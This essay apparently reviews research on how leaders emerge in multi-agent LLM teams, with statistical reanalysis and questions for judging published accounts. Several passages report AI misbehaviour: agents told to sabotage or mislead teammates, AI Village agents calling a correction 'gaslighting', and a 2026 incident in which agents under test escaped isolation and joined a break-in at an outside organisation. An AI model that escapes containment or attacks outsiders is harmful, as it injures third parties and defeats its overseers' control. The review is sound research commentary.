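Even in a free forum, the result depends on what researchers count. A single post in the forum that Wang and colleagues built can run to 64,000 characters, enough for a whole solution file. An agent that pastes in three files could rank first by word count even if another agent posts fifty short notes and leads by message count. Word count seems closer to speaking time, but a teammate that only scans the titles misses most of the words. It makes sense to calculate each agent's share of both words and messages, leaving out pasted code.

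In a team made of copies of one model, no agent is lastingly more capable than the others, though one can be ahead because it tried a lucky setting. The forum runs can therefore be used to test whether agents follow a teammate that is currently ahead, but not whether they follow a more capable one.

### A regression with two predictors

The test starts before the team meets. Researchers give each agent the task alone several times and record its average score, S. They then put the agents in teams without roles and measure each agent's message share, M, and its leadership, L, for which the share of followed directives is a good choice. After rescaling all three so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they fit one equation to the agents from many runs:

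L = a + b₁S + b₂M + error

The coefficient b₁ estimates how much more an agent leads than another that talks just as much but has a solo score one standard deviation lower. Similarly, b₂ compares agents that are equally good alone but talk different amounts.

| b₁ (solo score) | b₂ (message share) | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Near zero | Agents follow the ablest teammate, however little it writes |
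| Near zero | Positive | Agents follow the most talkative teammate, as in the babble hypothesis |
| Positive | Positive | Ability and talk both help |
| Negative | Positive | Abler agents get on with the work while a weaker one organises |
| Near zero | Near zero | Something else decides, such as turn order, timing or luck |

In an invented set of runs, leadership has a correlation of 0.4 with solo score and 0.6 with message share, and the two predictors have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The coefficients are then

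b₁ = (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.06

b₂ = (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.56

Solo score looked like a reasonable predictor of leadership on its own, but it added almost nothing once we accounted for how much each agent talked. Ability may still matter indirectly, if more capable agents lead because they have more to say. Researchers should therefore report results both for solo score alone and for the two predictors together.

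Message share is partly tied to leadership by definition, because directives are themselves messages. One solution is to calculate message share from only the first hour's messages without directives, then measure leadership over the remaining hours. This also helps with the problem of leaders talking more because they lead.

The test needs much more data if talk and ability are strongly correlated. If their correlation is r, estimating their coefficients with the same precision takes 1/(1 − r²) times as many observations as it would if they were uncorrelated. This is about 1.6 times as many for a correlation of 0.6 and 5.3 times as many for 0.9.

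More runs don't help if they always use the same four models, since there are only four levels of ability to compare. Any other difference between those models could explain who leads, and El Kandoussi found that models differ considerably in how they behave in a group. Using many tasks is better, because a model that does well on one may do badly on another, so researchers can compare the same model across tasks.

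The cleanest solution is to assign both ability and talkativeness at random. Researchers could secretly give one randomly chosen agent useful information and another a larger allowance of posts. A model's style or speed therefore couldn't explain the result.

### Being ahead in the forum

Every forum post showed its author's best score, so agents could easily see who was ahead. In 203 runs on the groundwater task and a task about classifying points in a network, Wang and colleagues counted the posts that agreed with or rejected a teammate's post. The agent with the best score at the time received 17.5% of the agreements and 17.5% of the rejections.

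Equal shares of the agreements and rejections mean that other agents were no more inclined to agree with the leading agent than with anyone else. Overall, agreements outnumbered rejections by more than three to one. If there had been 3,000 agreements and 1,000 rejections, the leading agents would have received 525 agreements and 175 rejections, the same three-to-one ratio as their teammates.

The best scorer did get slightly more attention. Agents read its posts 1.26 times as often as they would have if reading were split equally among members, and the worst scorers' posts 0.85 times as often. In a team of ten, that would be 12.6% of all reading for the best scorer and 8.5% for one of the worst. Even this difference may be due to the posts' content and not the author's standing, because a post announcing a new best result is more useful to open.

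The agents may have been right not to defer to high scores. Agents could submit a teammate's solution as their own, and in one groundwater run eight of nine finished with the same score. A high score was therefore weak evidence that the agent who posted it had found the answer, and even weaker evidence that the same agent would find the next one.

### When one agent really does know more

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, created real differences in knowledge among the agents. Each team had four agents and no assigned roles. The agents first answered alone, then discussed the problem for four rounds, speaking in random order. They then answered again, and the majority answer counted as the team's.

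Three of the tasks came from research on human groups. In two, the agents ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, they ranked four candidates for student president. The researchers gave the information needed for a good ranking to one agent, the expert, and in some runs told the whole team which agent that was. They measured error by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position.

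| Task | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | Expert alone | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 25.1 | 25.4 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| Yacht | 31.8 | 30.6 | 21.4 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

A team of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion itself did little harm. The error rose when three of the four agents lacked the information.

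A team could fail because it didn't know who the expert was, or because it knew and didn't defer. Pappu and colleagues estimate the effect of the first cause from how much teams improved when told who the expert was, and the effect of the second from the gap that remained between the team and the expert. Naming the expert didn't help on the moon task, and on the yacht task it removed only about one point of error and left a gap of about ten, so the teams clearly failed to defer on both. On the student president task, naming the expert closed over two-fifths of the gap, so some of the failure there came from not identifying the expert.

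In the transcripts, agents compromised with the expert instead of deferring to it. In one moon discussion, the expert explained why a portable heater should stay low on the list. A teammate called its points valid, then proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the moon and student president tasks, teams that compromised more fell further short of the expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 with the size of the gap), and teams that deferred more came closer to it (−0.44 and −0.68). Teams also did worse when the expert itself gave way. The yacht results were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

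These agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are small and out of date. They could also defer to the expert when told to. The researchers used software to search for a better prompt for the moon task, and the resulting prompt instructed agents to copy the expert exactly. This reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. But agents can copy an expert on instruction without recognising its knowledge.

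### How much do mixed teams lose?

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five benchmarks with 100 questions each. They report that these teams fell 6.3 to 41.1% short of their "expert". The expert's score counts a question as correct if any member had the right answer, so the expert could be a different agent for every question, and no single member scored that high.

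| Benchmark | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | Best single member | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Teams that didn't know who the expert was did worse than their best single member on every benchmark. But on four of the five, the difference was two points or less, which could easily be chance with 100 questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the source of the 41.1%, the team was one point behind GPT-5 working alone. The larger loss, on MATH-500, came from a team whose best model scored 73.5% and whose two weakest scored 37.5% and 33.5%.

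Naming the expert for each question raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points on four of the benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, this closed more than half of the gap to the perfect selector, so these teams lost more accuracy by failing to spot the expert than by failing to defer. Pappu and colleagues conclude that failing to defer is the main problem overall, but that fits the two survival tasks much better than these three benchmarks. However, the researchers used the correct answers to choose whom to name, so nobody could give teams this hint in real use.

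The tendency to compromise also limits the damage that a bad agent can do. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, results hardly changed. Teams fell further behind their expert as they grew from two to four to eight agents. When every vote counts equally, it seems difficult for any single agent to take control of the discussion, whether it is the best informed or the worst.

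### Agents respond to a stated track record

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Convinced Whom?* that agents do take a peer's reliability into account, at least when told about it. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the lack of deference, that agents ignore reliability. They gave small open models a question, their own earlier answer, and a peer's argument for a different answer. A short note described the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions.

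The researchers then compared the probabilities the model gave to the peer's answer and to its own. The table converts the average effects into factors. A factor of 2 means the peer's answer became twice as likely relative to the model's own.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer's record goes from poor to strong | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Peer goes from ordinary person to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
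| A text appears as the model's own earlier answer instead of a peer's | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Track record mattered more than status in all three models. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. This may help explain why the effects of labels vary so much between experiments. Calling an agent "highly experienced" suggests a good record, while a title such as "team leader" may not.

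But agents in the forum could see scores and didn't agree more with the top-scoring agent. A note about someone's record on similar questions is easier to interpret than a best score that the author may have copied. The forum agents could also test a teammate's suggestion, so they had less reason to rely on its author.

The last row of the table suggests that an expert has to overcome each teammate's attachment to its earlier answer as well as prove that its own is better. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two answers without changing the text, and the models gave an answer considerably more weight when it appeared to be their own. For Qwen and Llama, swapping the labels had a larger effect than improving the peer's record, although the two experiments used different prompts.

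### Do longer messages win?

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment inspired by the babble hypothesis. One agent read the opinions of five peers and then made the final decision. The researchers told one of the peers to argue for a wrong answer, and varied the length of its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. Longer arguments made the deciding agent less accurate.

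This looks like babble, but a longer argument can also contain more reasons. Batra and colleagues tested the effects of a peer's reasoning and its answer separately. On Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning alone multiplied the relative probability of the peer's answer by about 3.7, while the answer alone multiplied it by 1.8. To isolate the effect of length, researchers could compare three paragraphs of new reasons with three paragraphs that repeat a single reason. If both were equally persuasive, length would be a better explanation than the number of reasons.

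Ko and colleagues also varied the ability of the peers that argued for wrong answers. Three such peers misled the deciding agent more when they ran on a larger model than when they ran on a smaller one from the same family. The more capable agents therefore had more influence even though they were wrong. A positive coefficient for solo score in the regression would be good news only if the more capable agents were also right more often in the team.

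The deciding agents ran on older models, such as Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, and current models may be harder to fool. On several tasks, a larger Qwen model misled Qwen-based deciding agents more than GPT-4o did. It would be worth checking whether agents in mixed teams mainly follow agents from their own model family.

*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) reports that, in games where players hide which side they are on, more active persuasion can make an agent more visible and help it steer the discussion. It can also attract suspicion, so it doesn't always bring more control. An agent's influence also depends on how many others support it. Batra and colleagues ran debates in which all three agents had equal turns. In groups that began split two to one and ended in agreement, the original majority won 73 to 83% of the time. An agent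 that speaks after another has endorsed its plan has an advantage that neither its solo score nor its message share measures.

### Organising is a separate skill

A solo score measures how well an agent does the task, but a leader also has to divide up work, notice duplication and settle disputes. In the groundwater run, agent_2 did these things, although agent_4 had made the discovery. The two agents were copies of the same model, so agent_2's position shows only that it took on the organising and its teammates cooperated, not that it had more talent for it.

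*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) describes a way to measure leadership skill in people. The researchers randomly assigned each human leader to six different teams of human followers and looked for leaders whose teams consistently did better than predicted. They compared these results with how well the same people directed teams of AI agents.

Researchers could do the same with agents in the leading role. They would predict each team's score from its members' solo scores, including the leader's. Each leader's organising score would be the actual team score minus the predicted one, averaged over many teams. Suppose that agent A scores 80 alone and agent B scores 60. With similar teammates, the predicted team score is 75 under A and 70 under B. If A's teams actually average 72 and B's average 76, A's organising score is −3 and B's is +6, so B is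 the better leader despite being worse at the task. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as leaders would not separate these two skills, because the stronger model may be better at both.

That gives each agent an organising score, which researchers can add to the regression for teams without an assigned leader. A positive coefficient on that score would mean that good organisers tend to become leaders. The evidence so far doesn't establish this, nor does it show that the agent most skilled at the task becomes the leader. Agents can respond to stated reliability and strong arguments, but the best-informed agent doesn't reliably persuade the others.

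The evidence on talk is also incomplete, because persuading an agent to change an answer isn't the same as getting it to carry out an order. Wang and colleagues' logs could fill part of this gap by showing whether, in the 149 runs with at least eight instructions to named teammates, the agents that posted most in the first hour had more of their later instructions carried out. All the agents in those runs are copies of one model, so differences in ability between models couldn't explain the result.

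## Comparing leaderless, appointed and elected teams

To find out whether a leader helps, researchers usually give only some teams a leader and compare the results. This avoids the problem that, in teams left to organize themselves, a leader may appear because the work is already going well. But giving a team a leader often changes other things, such as which agents can talk to each other, and these side effects explain much of the disagreement between the experiments.

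### With and without a leader

The oldest of the experiments used models that are long out of date. In *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams*, Guo and colleagues gave teams of three agents chores in a simulated home. To prepare afternoon tea, for example, the agents had to find items such as juice, wine and chocolate and bring them to the coffee table. Each agent could see only the room it was in and could carry two objects at a time. At every step, the agents took turns sending messages and then acted. The researchers counted the steps a team needed to finish and the average number of tokens the agents sent one another per step.

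The experiments compared four conditions. Some teams had no instructions on how to organise themselves. In others, a sentence in the prompts made Agent 1 the leader. A third group elected a new leader about every ten steps, and in the fourth condition a person replaced the leading agent. The table shows the results for teams of three GPT-4 agents, including a variant in which the other agents could correct the leader.

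| Condition | Steps to finish | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| No organisation | 57.75 | 67 |
| Designated leader | 54.70 | 55 |
| Designated leader whom others may correct | 50.70 | 63 |
| Elected leader | 49.20 | 135 |

Naming a leader made these teams about 5% faster. It made two other kinds of team about 10% faster: teams of three GPT-3.5-turbo agents went from 103 steps to 93, and teams with one GPT-4 and two GPT-3.5-turbo agents went from 81 to 73. The paper's introduction mentions gains of up to 30%, but in its full table of results no team led by an agent was more than 15% faster than the leaderless one. With 20 runs per condition, each of the three differences could be due to chance. Together they are stronger evidence, because all three favor having a leader and combining them gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02.

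In the leaderless mixed teams, about half of the behaviour in the agents' messages consisted of assigning tasks, correcting plans or asking for help. This caused problems because several agents did it at once. In one case, Agent 1 told Agent 3 to check the bathroom cabinet, and Agent 2 told it to check the kitchen. When a team had a designated leader, the other agents gave fewer orders.

A much larger and more recent experiment, Dochkina's *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, seems to favour less central control. The paper reports more than 25,000 runs, although the tasks in its design table add up to 20,810. The tasks were invented office assignments, such as planning a company's move to stricter network security. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on each of accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, for a total of 4 to 16.

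Three of the coordination protocols matter here. In the first, a coordinator reads the task and assigns roles, and the other agents then work at the same time. In the sequential protocol, agents work one after another in a fixed order. Each reads what the earlier agents have finished, then chooses its own role or sits the task out. In the protocol that Dochkina calls fully autonomous, all agents choose roles and work simultaneously. They know which roles the others took in earlier tasks but can't see what anyone is doing in the current one.

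| Protocol | 8 agents on GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Coordinator | 10.2 | 12.3 |
| Fully autonomous | 8.0 | no figure |

In Dochkina's two main results, the sequential protocol beat the coordinator by 14% and full autonomy by 44%. The 14% comes from the right-hand column and the 44% from the left-hand one, so they cover different models, team sizes and mixes of tasks. With two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, the sequential protocol beat the coordinator by about 12%.

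These results don't show that teams do best when nobody is in charge. In the left-hand column, the coordinator beat the fully autonomous teams by 27%. The sequential protocol also causes delays, because the sixteenth agent can't start until the other fifteen have finished. A language model did the scoring, so some of the advantage could come from a preference for longer answers, a possible bias that Dochkina acknowledges.

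The shallow hierarchies that formed in Dochkina's teams had an average depth of 1.22 on the easiest tasks and 1.56 on the hardest. Depth here is the length of the longest chain of agents that depend on one another, though an agent can depend on a teammate's work without taking orders from that teammate.

The strongest evidence against a manager comes from the orchestrated teams of Wang and colleagues, in which nine workers could communicate only with the orchestrator. The researchers tested these teams on the groundwater search, classifying points in a network, and writing fast code for a graphics chip. On all three tasks, the orchestrated teams did worse than both flat teams with a forum and the same number of agents working alone.

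On the groundwater task, the best of ten orchestrated teams scored 68.4. The average flat team scored 76.5, and the best of ten flat teams scored about 109. The expected best score among ten agents working alone was 79.9, also higher than the best score from the orchestrated teams, which had a hundred agents in total.

The orchestrator's own work didn't count, which left nine agents searching instead of ten, but this should explain little of the result. Individual scores on the task had a standard deviation of 18.9 points, and if they follow a normal distribution, the best of nine agents is on average only about one point below the best of ten.

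### Electing a leader instead of appointing one

In the household experiment, teams with elected leaders took 5.5 fewer steps than teams with a designated one. Guo and colleagues report this as t(38) = 1.84, p < .05. The t-value divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error, and the published averages and standard deviations reproduce it:

t = (54.70 − 49.20) / √((8.92² + 9.97²) / 20) = 5.50 / 2.99 ≈ 1.84

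The p-value for the difference between elected and designated leaders is about 0.04 in a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement, and about 0.07 in a two-sided test, which also allows for elections slowing a team down. The two-sided test seems fairer, since voting takes time and could easily have slowed these teams down. By that standard, the experiment doesn't establish that elected leaders are better than designated ones. The gap between elected and leaderless teams is larger, at 8.55 steps, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.03.

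Even if elected teams were faster, the elections may not have been the reason. In their prompts, agents in elected teams were told to follow the leader's instructions after the vote, while agents in teams with a designated leader were told only that Agent 1 was the leader and would coordinate the task. The elected teams also sent about two and a half times as many tokens per step, which may have helped them share what they found.

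The agents don't seem to have chosen their leaders very carefully. In one election, Agent 2 nominated Agent 1 for being the first to propose a search strategy, although Agent 1 hadn't proposed any. For GPT-4 teams, letting agents correct a designated leader worked almost as well as elections and used less than half as many tokens per step. It didn't improve GPT-3.5-turbo teams.

The fishing experiment in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* is a better test of elections because the leaders differed in character. Faulkner and colleagues had eight agents share a lake that could hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decided how much to catch. The remaining stock then grew by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the lake's limit. The game ended after six months, or earlier if less than about five tons remained.

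A leader wrote a plan before the harvest but couldn't force anyone to follow it. After the harvest, the leader saw what everyone had caught and opened the discussion. The researchers gave each leader one of four profiles: altruistic (puts the group first), prosocial (balances its own gain against the group's), individualistic (cares only about its own gain) or competitive (wants to do better than the others). In the elected groups, four candidates proposed plans each month and the other agents voted.

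Faulkner and colleagues ran this experiment with three models, with prompts that encouraged either honesty or concealment, and with some groups of 20. The table weights the eight resulting settings equally.

| Group | Tons caught in total | Months survived |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 120 | 3.0 |
| Elected leader | 172 | 4.7 |
| Designated prosocial leader | 188 | 5.5 |
| Designated altruistic leader | 170 | 5.3 |
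| Designated individualistic leader | 141 | 2.6 |
| Designated competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 |

Averaging the paper's tables with each setting counted equally, elected groups caught 43% more fish and survived 58% longer than leaderless groups. The paper reports larger gains of 55.4% and 128.6%, which can't be reproduced this way.

Some of the improvement may come from the candidates themselves. Four of the eight agents in an elected group had candidate profiles, and they kept fishing when out of office. If a full lake doubles each month, eight agents can take 50 tons in total, or 6.25 each, without reducing next month's stock. The altruistic and prosocial candidates usually took less than that. Leaderless groups had no such members, so they might have done better with the same mix of agents, even without an election.

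A designated prosocial leader provides a cleaner comparison, because it replaces only one ordinary agent. Groups with such a leader caught more than leaderless groups in all eight settings. With GPT-4o and honest prompts, leaderless groups caught about 62 tons per month, or 7.8 per agent. Groups with a prosocial leader caught about 38 tons per month, with the leader taking 4.9 and the other agents 4.7 each. The ordinary agents therefore caught roughly 40% less than those in leaderless groups, which is good evidence that they were following the leader's plans.

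Groups with a designated prosocial leader also caught more than elected groups in seven of the eight settings. Elections helped mainly by avoiding bad leaders. On average, elected groups caught 14% more than groups with designated leaders, but only 3% more without the competitive leaders. Competitive leaders helped empty the lake almost at once, often by taking a third or more of the fish themselves. A group that doesn't know its leader's character in advance still has a good reason to want a vote.

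The power to remove a leader is useful only if voters use it, and in the public goods game with elected managers they almost never did.

### Better leaders and better styles

Guo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a better leader than GPT-3.5-turbo, but their evidence is weak. Teams of one GPT-4 and two GPT-3.5-turbo agents averaged 73.3 steps with GPT-4 in charge and 75.65 with GPT-3.5-turbo in charge. Individual runs varied by about 16 steps, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

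The gap was wider in teams of five, at 39.67 steps against 48.5. But an average of 20 whole numbers can't end in .67, so the number of runs must have been different, probably three. When the other two agents ran on Llama2-70B, the order reversed, and the team took 83.67 steps under GPT-4 and 76 under Llama. Teams with human leaders finished faster than those led by GPT-4 and needed less communication, but only three people took part.

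*Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) compares three leadership styles from management theory by turning them into rules for running a discussion. Three agents first answered a question separately. The rules then determined whether they should revise their answers, explore other ideas or finish. The "transactional" rule accepts answers that meet a standard and sends back the rest. The "transformational" rule gives the team a common goal and each agent a different line of inquiry. The "situational" rule reopens the discussion when the agents disagree and closes it when they agree.

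No style was best across the twelve combinations of three models and four kinds of questions. The only clear improvement over an undirected discussion came from the situational rule, which raised accuracy from 43.3% to 51.3% when agents running on Llama 4 Scout answered questions about social norms. In the other eleven combinations, no style reliably beat a simple majority vote on the agents' first answers.

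Kwak suggests that directing a discussion helps only when the first majority is often wrong and the agents can find the right answer but wouldn't through ordinary discussion. This makes sense, but Kwak presents it as a hypothesis, and the evidence that direction helps under these conditions comes from one combination. The styles are also sets of rules applied to a team from outside, so comparing them can show when steering a discussion might help, but not whether an agent would steer it well.

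### Why the experiments disagree

The biggest difference between the experiments may be whether workers can share information without going through the leader. In the household teams, any agent could message any other and choose its own actions, and having a leader helped a little. In Wang and colleagues' orchestrated teams, everything went through the manager, and the results were much worse. Judging by the groundwater scores, the workers' isolation probably wasn't the cause. Each cell in this table shows what ten agents achieved.

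| | Agents share a forum | Agents can't contact each other |
|---|---|---|
| No manager | 76.5 on average | 79.9, the expected best of ten separate agents |
| Manager | not tested | at most 68.4 on average |

Both groups in the right-hand column were isolated agents, but those with a manager scored at least 11 points lower, so isolation can't fully explain their low scores. Under their prompt, workers didn't choose their own experiments and weren't supposed to start their own work while idle. An agent working alone could submit another answer whenever the two-minute limit allowed, but a worker with no assignment had to wait. A manager might do much better in the untested cell, where workers could use the forum and keep working between assignments.

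Wang and colleagues also describe the manager as a bottleneck. To see how this can happen, suppose a manager needs three minutes to read a report and write the next assignment, and each assignment takes a worker 20 minutes. The manager can hand out at most 20 assignments per hour, which is 400 minutes of work. Nine workers have 540 minutes available in that hour, so they are idle for at least a quarter of their time. If each assignment took an hour, the manager could keep up. A manager is therefore most likely to slow a team down when the work comes in short steps, as it does when agents can test a new answer every two minutes.

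Duplicated effort matters more in tasks like Dochkina's office assignments, where an answer needs contributions from several fields. If three agents all choose to be the security expert, the legal part may be missing. A coordinator prevents this by assigning roles, which probably explains why teams with a coordinator beat the fully autonomous ones. Agents that can read one another's finished work can avoid duplication without a coordinator. They can also respond to what their teammates produced, whereas the coordinator has to plan everything before any work exists.

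In Wang and colleagues' experiments, only a team's best submission counted, so duplicated work wasted an attempt but didn't make the final answer incomplete. Independent agents also try different things, and only one of them has to succeed. A manager that sends everyone in the same direction reduces this variety. The orchestrator's prompt warned against putting two workers on the same idea, but the orchestrator's ideas may still have been too similar.

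Agents sharing a resource need to agree on a limit, and a leader can propose one. This can help even when the resource is in no danger of collapse. In Faulkner and colleagues' lake, leaderless groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents with honest prompts survived almost the full six months but caught only 114 tons of fish in total. Groups with elected leaders survived about as long and caught 213 tons. The leaderless agents left a lot of fish that they could safely have caught.

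A group may also be able to agree on limits without a leader. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery wrote their own rules and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, doing so raised the share of groups in which everyone survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to keep all five alive.

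Model strength is a less certain explanation. In the household experiment, a leader helped GPT-3.5-turbo teams more than GPT-4 teams, but the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance. In Kwak's study, the only improvement came with the weakest of the three models. Dochkina found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5% better when agents chose their own roles than when they had fixed ones, while GLM-5 did 9.6% worse.

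Dochkina's result concerns fixed roles, which somebody can assign without putting any agent in charge, so it doesn't show that weaker models need a manager. GLM-5, like Claude, did better with the sequential protocol than with a coordinator. A weak model may benefit from more direction, but a manager running on the same model will give weak directions. This may be part of what went wrong in the orchestrated teams, where the manager and workers all ran on the fairly small Qwen3.8-27B.

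### What about leaders that emerge?

None of these experiments compares an emergent leader with a designated or elected one, so applying their results to emergent leaders would be risky. The orchestrator in Wang and colleagues' experiment controlled all assignments from the first minute, whether or not its plans were good. Agent_2, the emergent leader in the groundwater run, did not have that control, and its teammates could have stopped following it if its plans had been poor. The failure of orchestrated teams is therefore weak evidence that agent_2 did any harm.

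A designated leader also doesn't always lead. Guo and colleagues had a language model review each household run and rank the agents' leadership. In one published example, Agent 2 was supposed to be the main leader but often stayed silent. Agent 3, which had no leading role, took the initiative and found most of the items, and the reviewing model ranked it first. An average for teams with a designated leader can include runs in which another agent did much of the leading.

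Comparing the scores of flat teams that produced a leader with those that didn't is not enough to show whether leaders help, because the leader could be a result of how the work was going. Agent_2 took charge just after a teammate's breakthrough, so its team already had something worth organising around. In other teams, a leader might step in because everyone is stuck. Even if leaders had no effect on the score, the first pattern would make them look helpful and the second would make them look harmful.

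A better experiment would start from the same moment in the same run:

1. Run many flat teams on one task, saving every agent's memory and files at regular intervals.
2. After three hours, find the teams in which one agent has most of the followed directives.
3. Restart each of these teams several times from the saved point. Leave some copies unchanged. In others, remove the leader's instructions from its posts but keep its results. In a third set, announce a randomly chosen teammate as leader, and in a fourth, hold an election.
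4. Let all the copies finish and compare their scores.

Comparing the first two versions would show whether the emergent leader's instructions helped. The other two would show whether a designated or elected leader could have done just as well. All four versions would start with the same discoveries, so an earlier breakthrough couldn't explain differences between them.

The number of copies needed depends on how much scores vary. Groundwater scores for teams of ten had a standard deviation of 19.5 points. If smaller teams vary about as much, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% probability would take about 2 × 7.84 × 19.5² / 10² ≈ 60 copies of each version. Copies that share a starting point should vary less, so fewer might be enough.

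Finding the leaders would cost more than the copies. If about one groundwater run in 20 produces a dominant agent, finding 30 leaders would take about 600 runs. Wang and colleagues put the cost of running one agent for twelve hours at $18.16, so 600 full runs with five agents each would cost about $54,000. Stopping teams that have no leader after three hours would save most of that.

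## Judging a published account of an emergent leader

Most people learn about an emergent leader from a post or news article, and few open the log. By the time the story reaches them, several people or models have usually retold it. Each had to leave things out, and some added things. A reader can often find out what changed by tracing the story back one retelling at a time.

### From the log to the headline

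The log of a long project is too long for one person to read. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, note that transcripts of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, reading 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words, would take 5,000 hours, which is about two and a half years of full-time work. So a person or, often, another model has to choose which parts to look at.

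The log also contains the agents' own accounts of events, which may be wrong even before an outsider summarises them. Kozobarich describes a day when agents in the AI Village searched for a document that they had hallucinated. When people told them it didn't exist, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting. Their logs proved only that they had searched for it. One of the agents later wrote a history of the Village and called this a formative moment, when agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". A writer who relied on that history could misreport a hallucination as a group defying its managers.

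Agents can also look up the past with a search tool. According to AI Village, another AI reads the transcript for the relevant period and writes the answer. If an agent copies that answer into its notes, its statement about who led last month summarizes another AI's summary of the transcript.

The next step is a summary for the public, which AI Digest provides on a page for each of the Village's goals. The page on the January election carries the warning "Summarized by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so might contain inaccuracies". It says the agents voted at 11:25 a.m. on Day 279, before the organisers announced the election at 18:00 the same day. The announcement time is presumably in UTC and the voting time in Pacific time, which would put the announcement at 10 a.m. Pacific. A mix-up like this could make the wrong agent appear to have proposed a plan first.

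The summary also adds drama by saying that Claude Opus 4.5 "emerged as the debugging hero", citing the six missing scenes that Opus wrote. A reader can check the scenes in the files, but "hero" is the summarising model's opinion. The same page says that Gemini 2.5 Pro kept posting, about every 45 seconds, that it was waiting. At that rate it would write 80 messages an hour, so a simple message count could make Gemini look like the dominant agent. Neither writing scenes nor announcing that you are waiting is the same as directing other agents.

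Professional investigators have the same difficulty. The 1,200 or so agents in the July 2026 incident were taking an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they found each other through a shared store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at an outside organisation. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports the investigators' warning that their analysis relied heavily on automated tools and may overstate how much the agents coordinated.

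Some of these agents invented the same scheme for addressing messages without seeing anyone else use it. A model looking for coordination could easily describe the first agent to use it as the leader and the later ones as its followers.

Simon worked from published accounts, without the full transcripts, and tries to separate direct quotations from the investigators' paraphrases and Simon's own interpretation. The account still loses some precision. Simon writes that one agent issued "a large share of the assignments". The investigators' figure, apparently for the same agent, was about 10% while it was active. That is a lot for one agent among hundreds, but many readers will take "a large share" to mean a majority. Simon also describes an "emergent hierarchy", and carefully limits this to temporary delegation that other agents accepted, without stable ranks, enforceable commands or control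 over resources. People who repeat the phrase are likely to leave out those limits.

The headline is the last and shortest version of the account. Angelo (2026) wrote about the five simulated towns of Emergence World in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. The full headline adds that Grok "committed 180 crimes and went extinct within 4 days". Each model had only one run, so nobody can tell whether a town failed because of its model or an unlucky start, but the headline presents the result as a ranking of models.

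### Seven questions to ask

These questions cover most of what gets lost between the log and the headline.

1. How many runs were there, including those without a leader? Wang and colleagues reported 707, so readers can tell how rare their five cases were.
2. How did the writer choose the case? Suppose that a leader emerges in one run out of 100, and that 100 people each watch one run. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them sees a leader, and that person has the best story to post.
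3. Did the researchers publish the prompts? Readers need the other agents' prompts as well as the leader's, because seeding can be in either.
4. Can outsiders read the logs? Excerpts help, but the person who picked them already had a story in mind.
5. Did anyone compare the orders with what the other agents did? Without this, the account can show that an agent gave orders but not that it led.
6. Did anyone test a rival explanation? The best test is to rerun the agents without the supposed cause.
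7. Is there a measure behind each human word? "Boss" could mean that an agent wrote most of the orders, that others obeyed it, or that its messages sounded rude.

Describing an agent with a word normally used for people can be fair if readers can see what the word refers to. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues put "the Politician" in the title of their paper on elected managers, but they also counted each model's private deal offers per 100 turns, so readers can judge whether the word is deserved.

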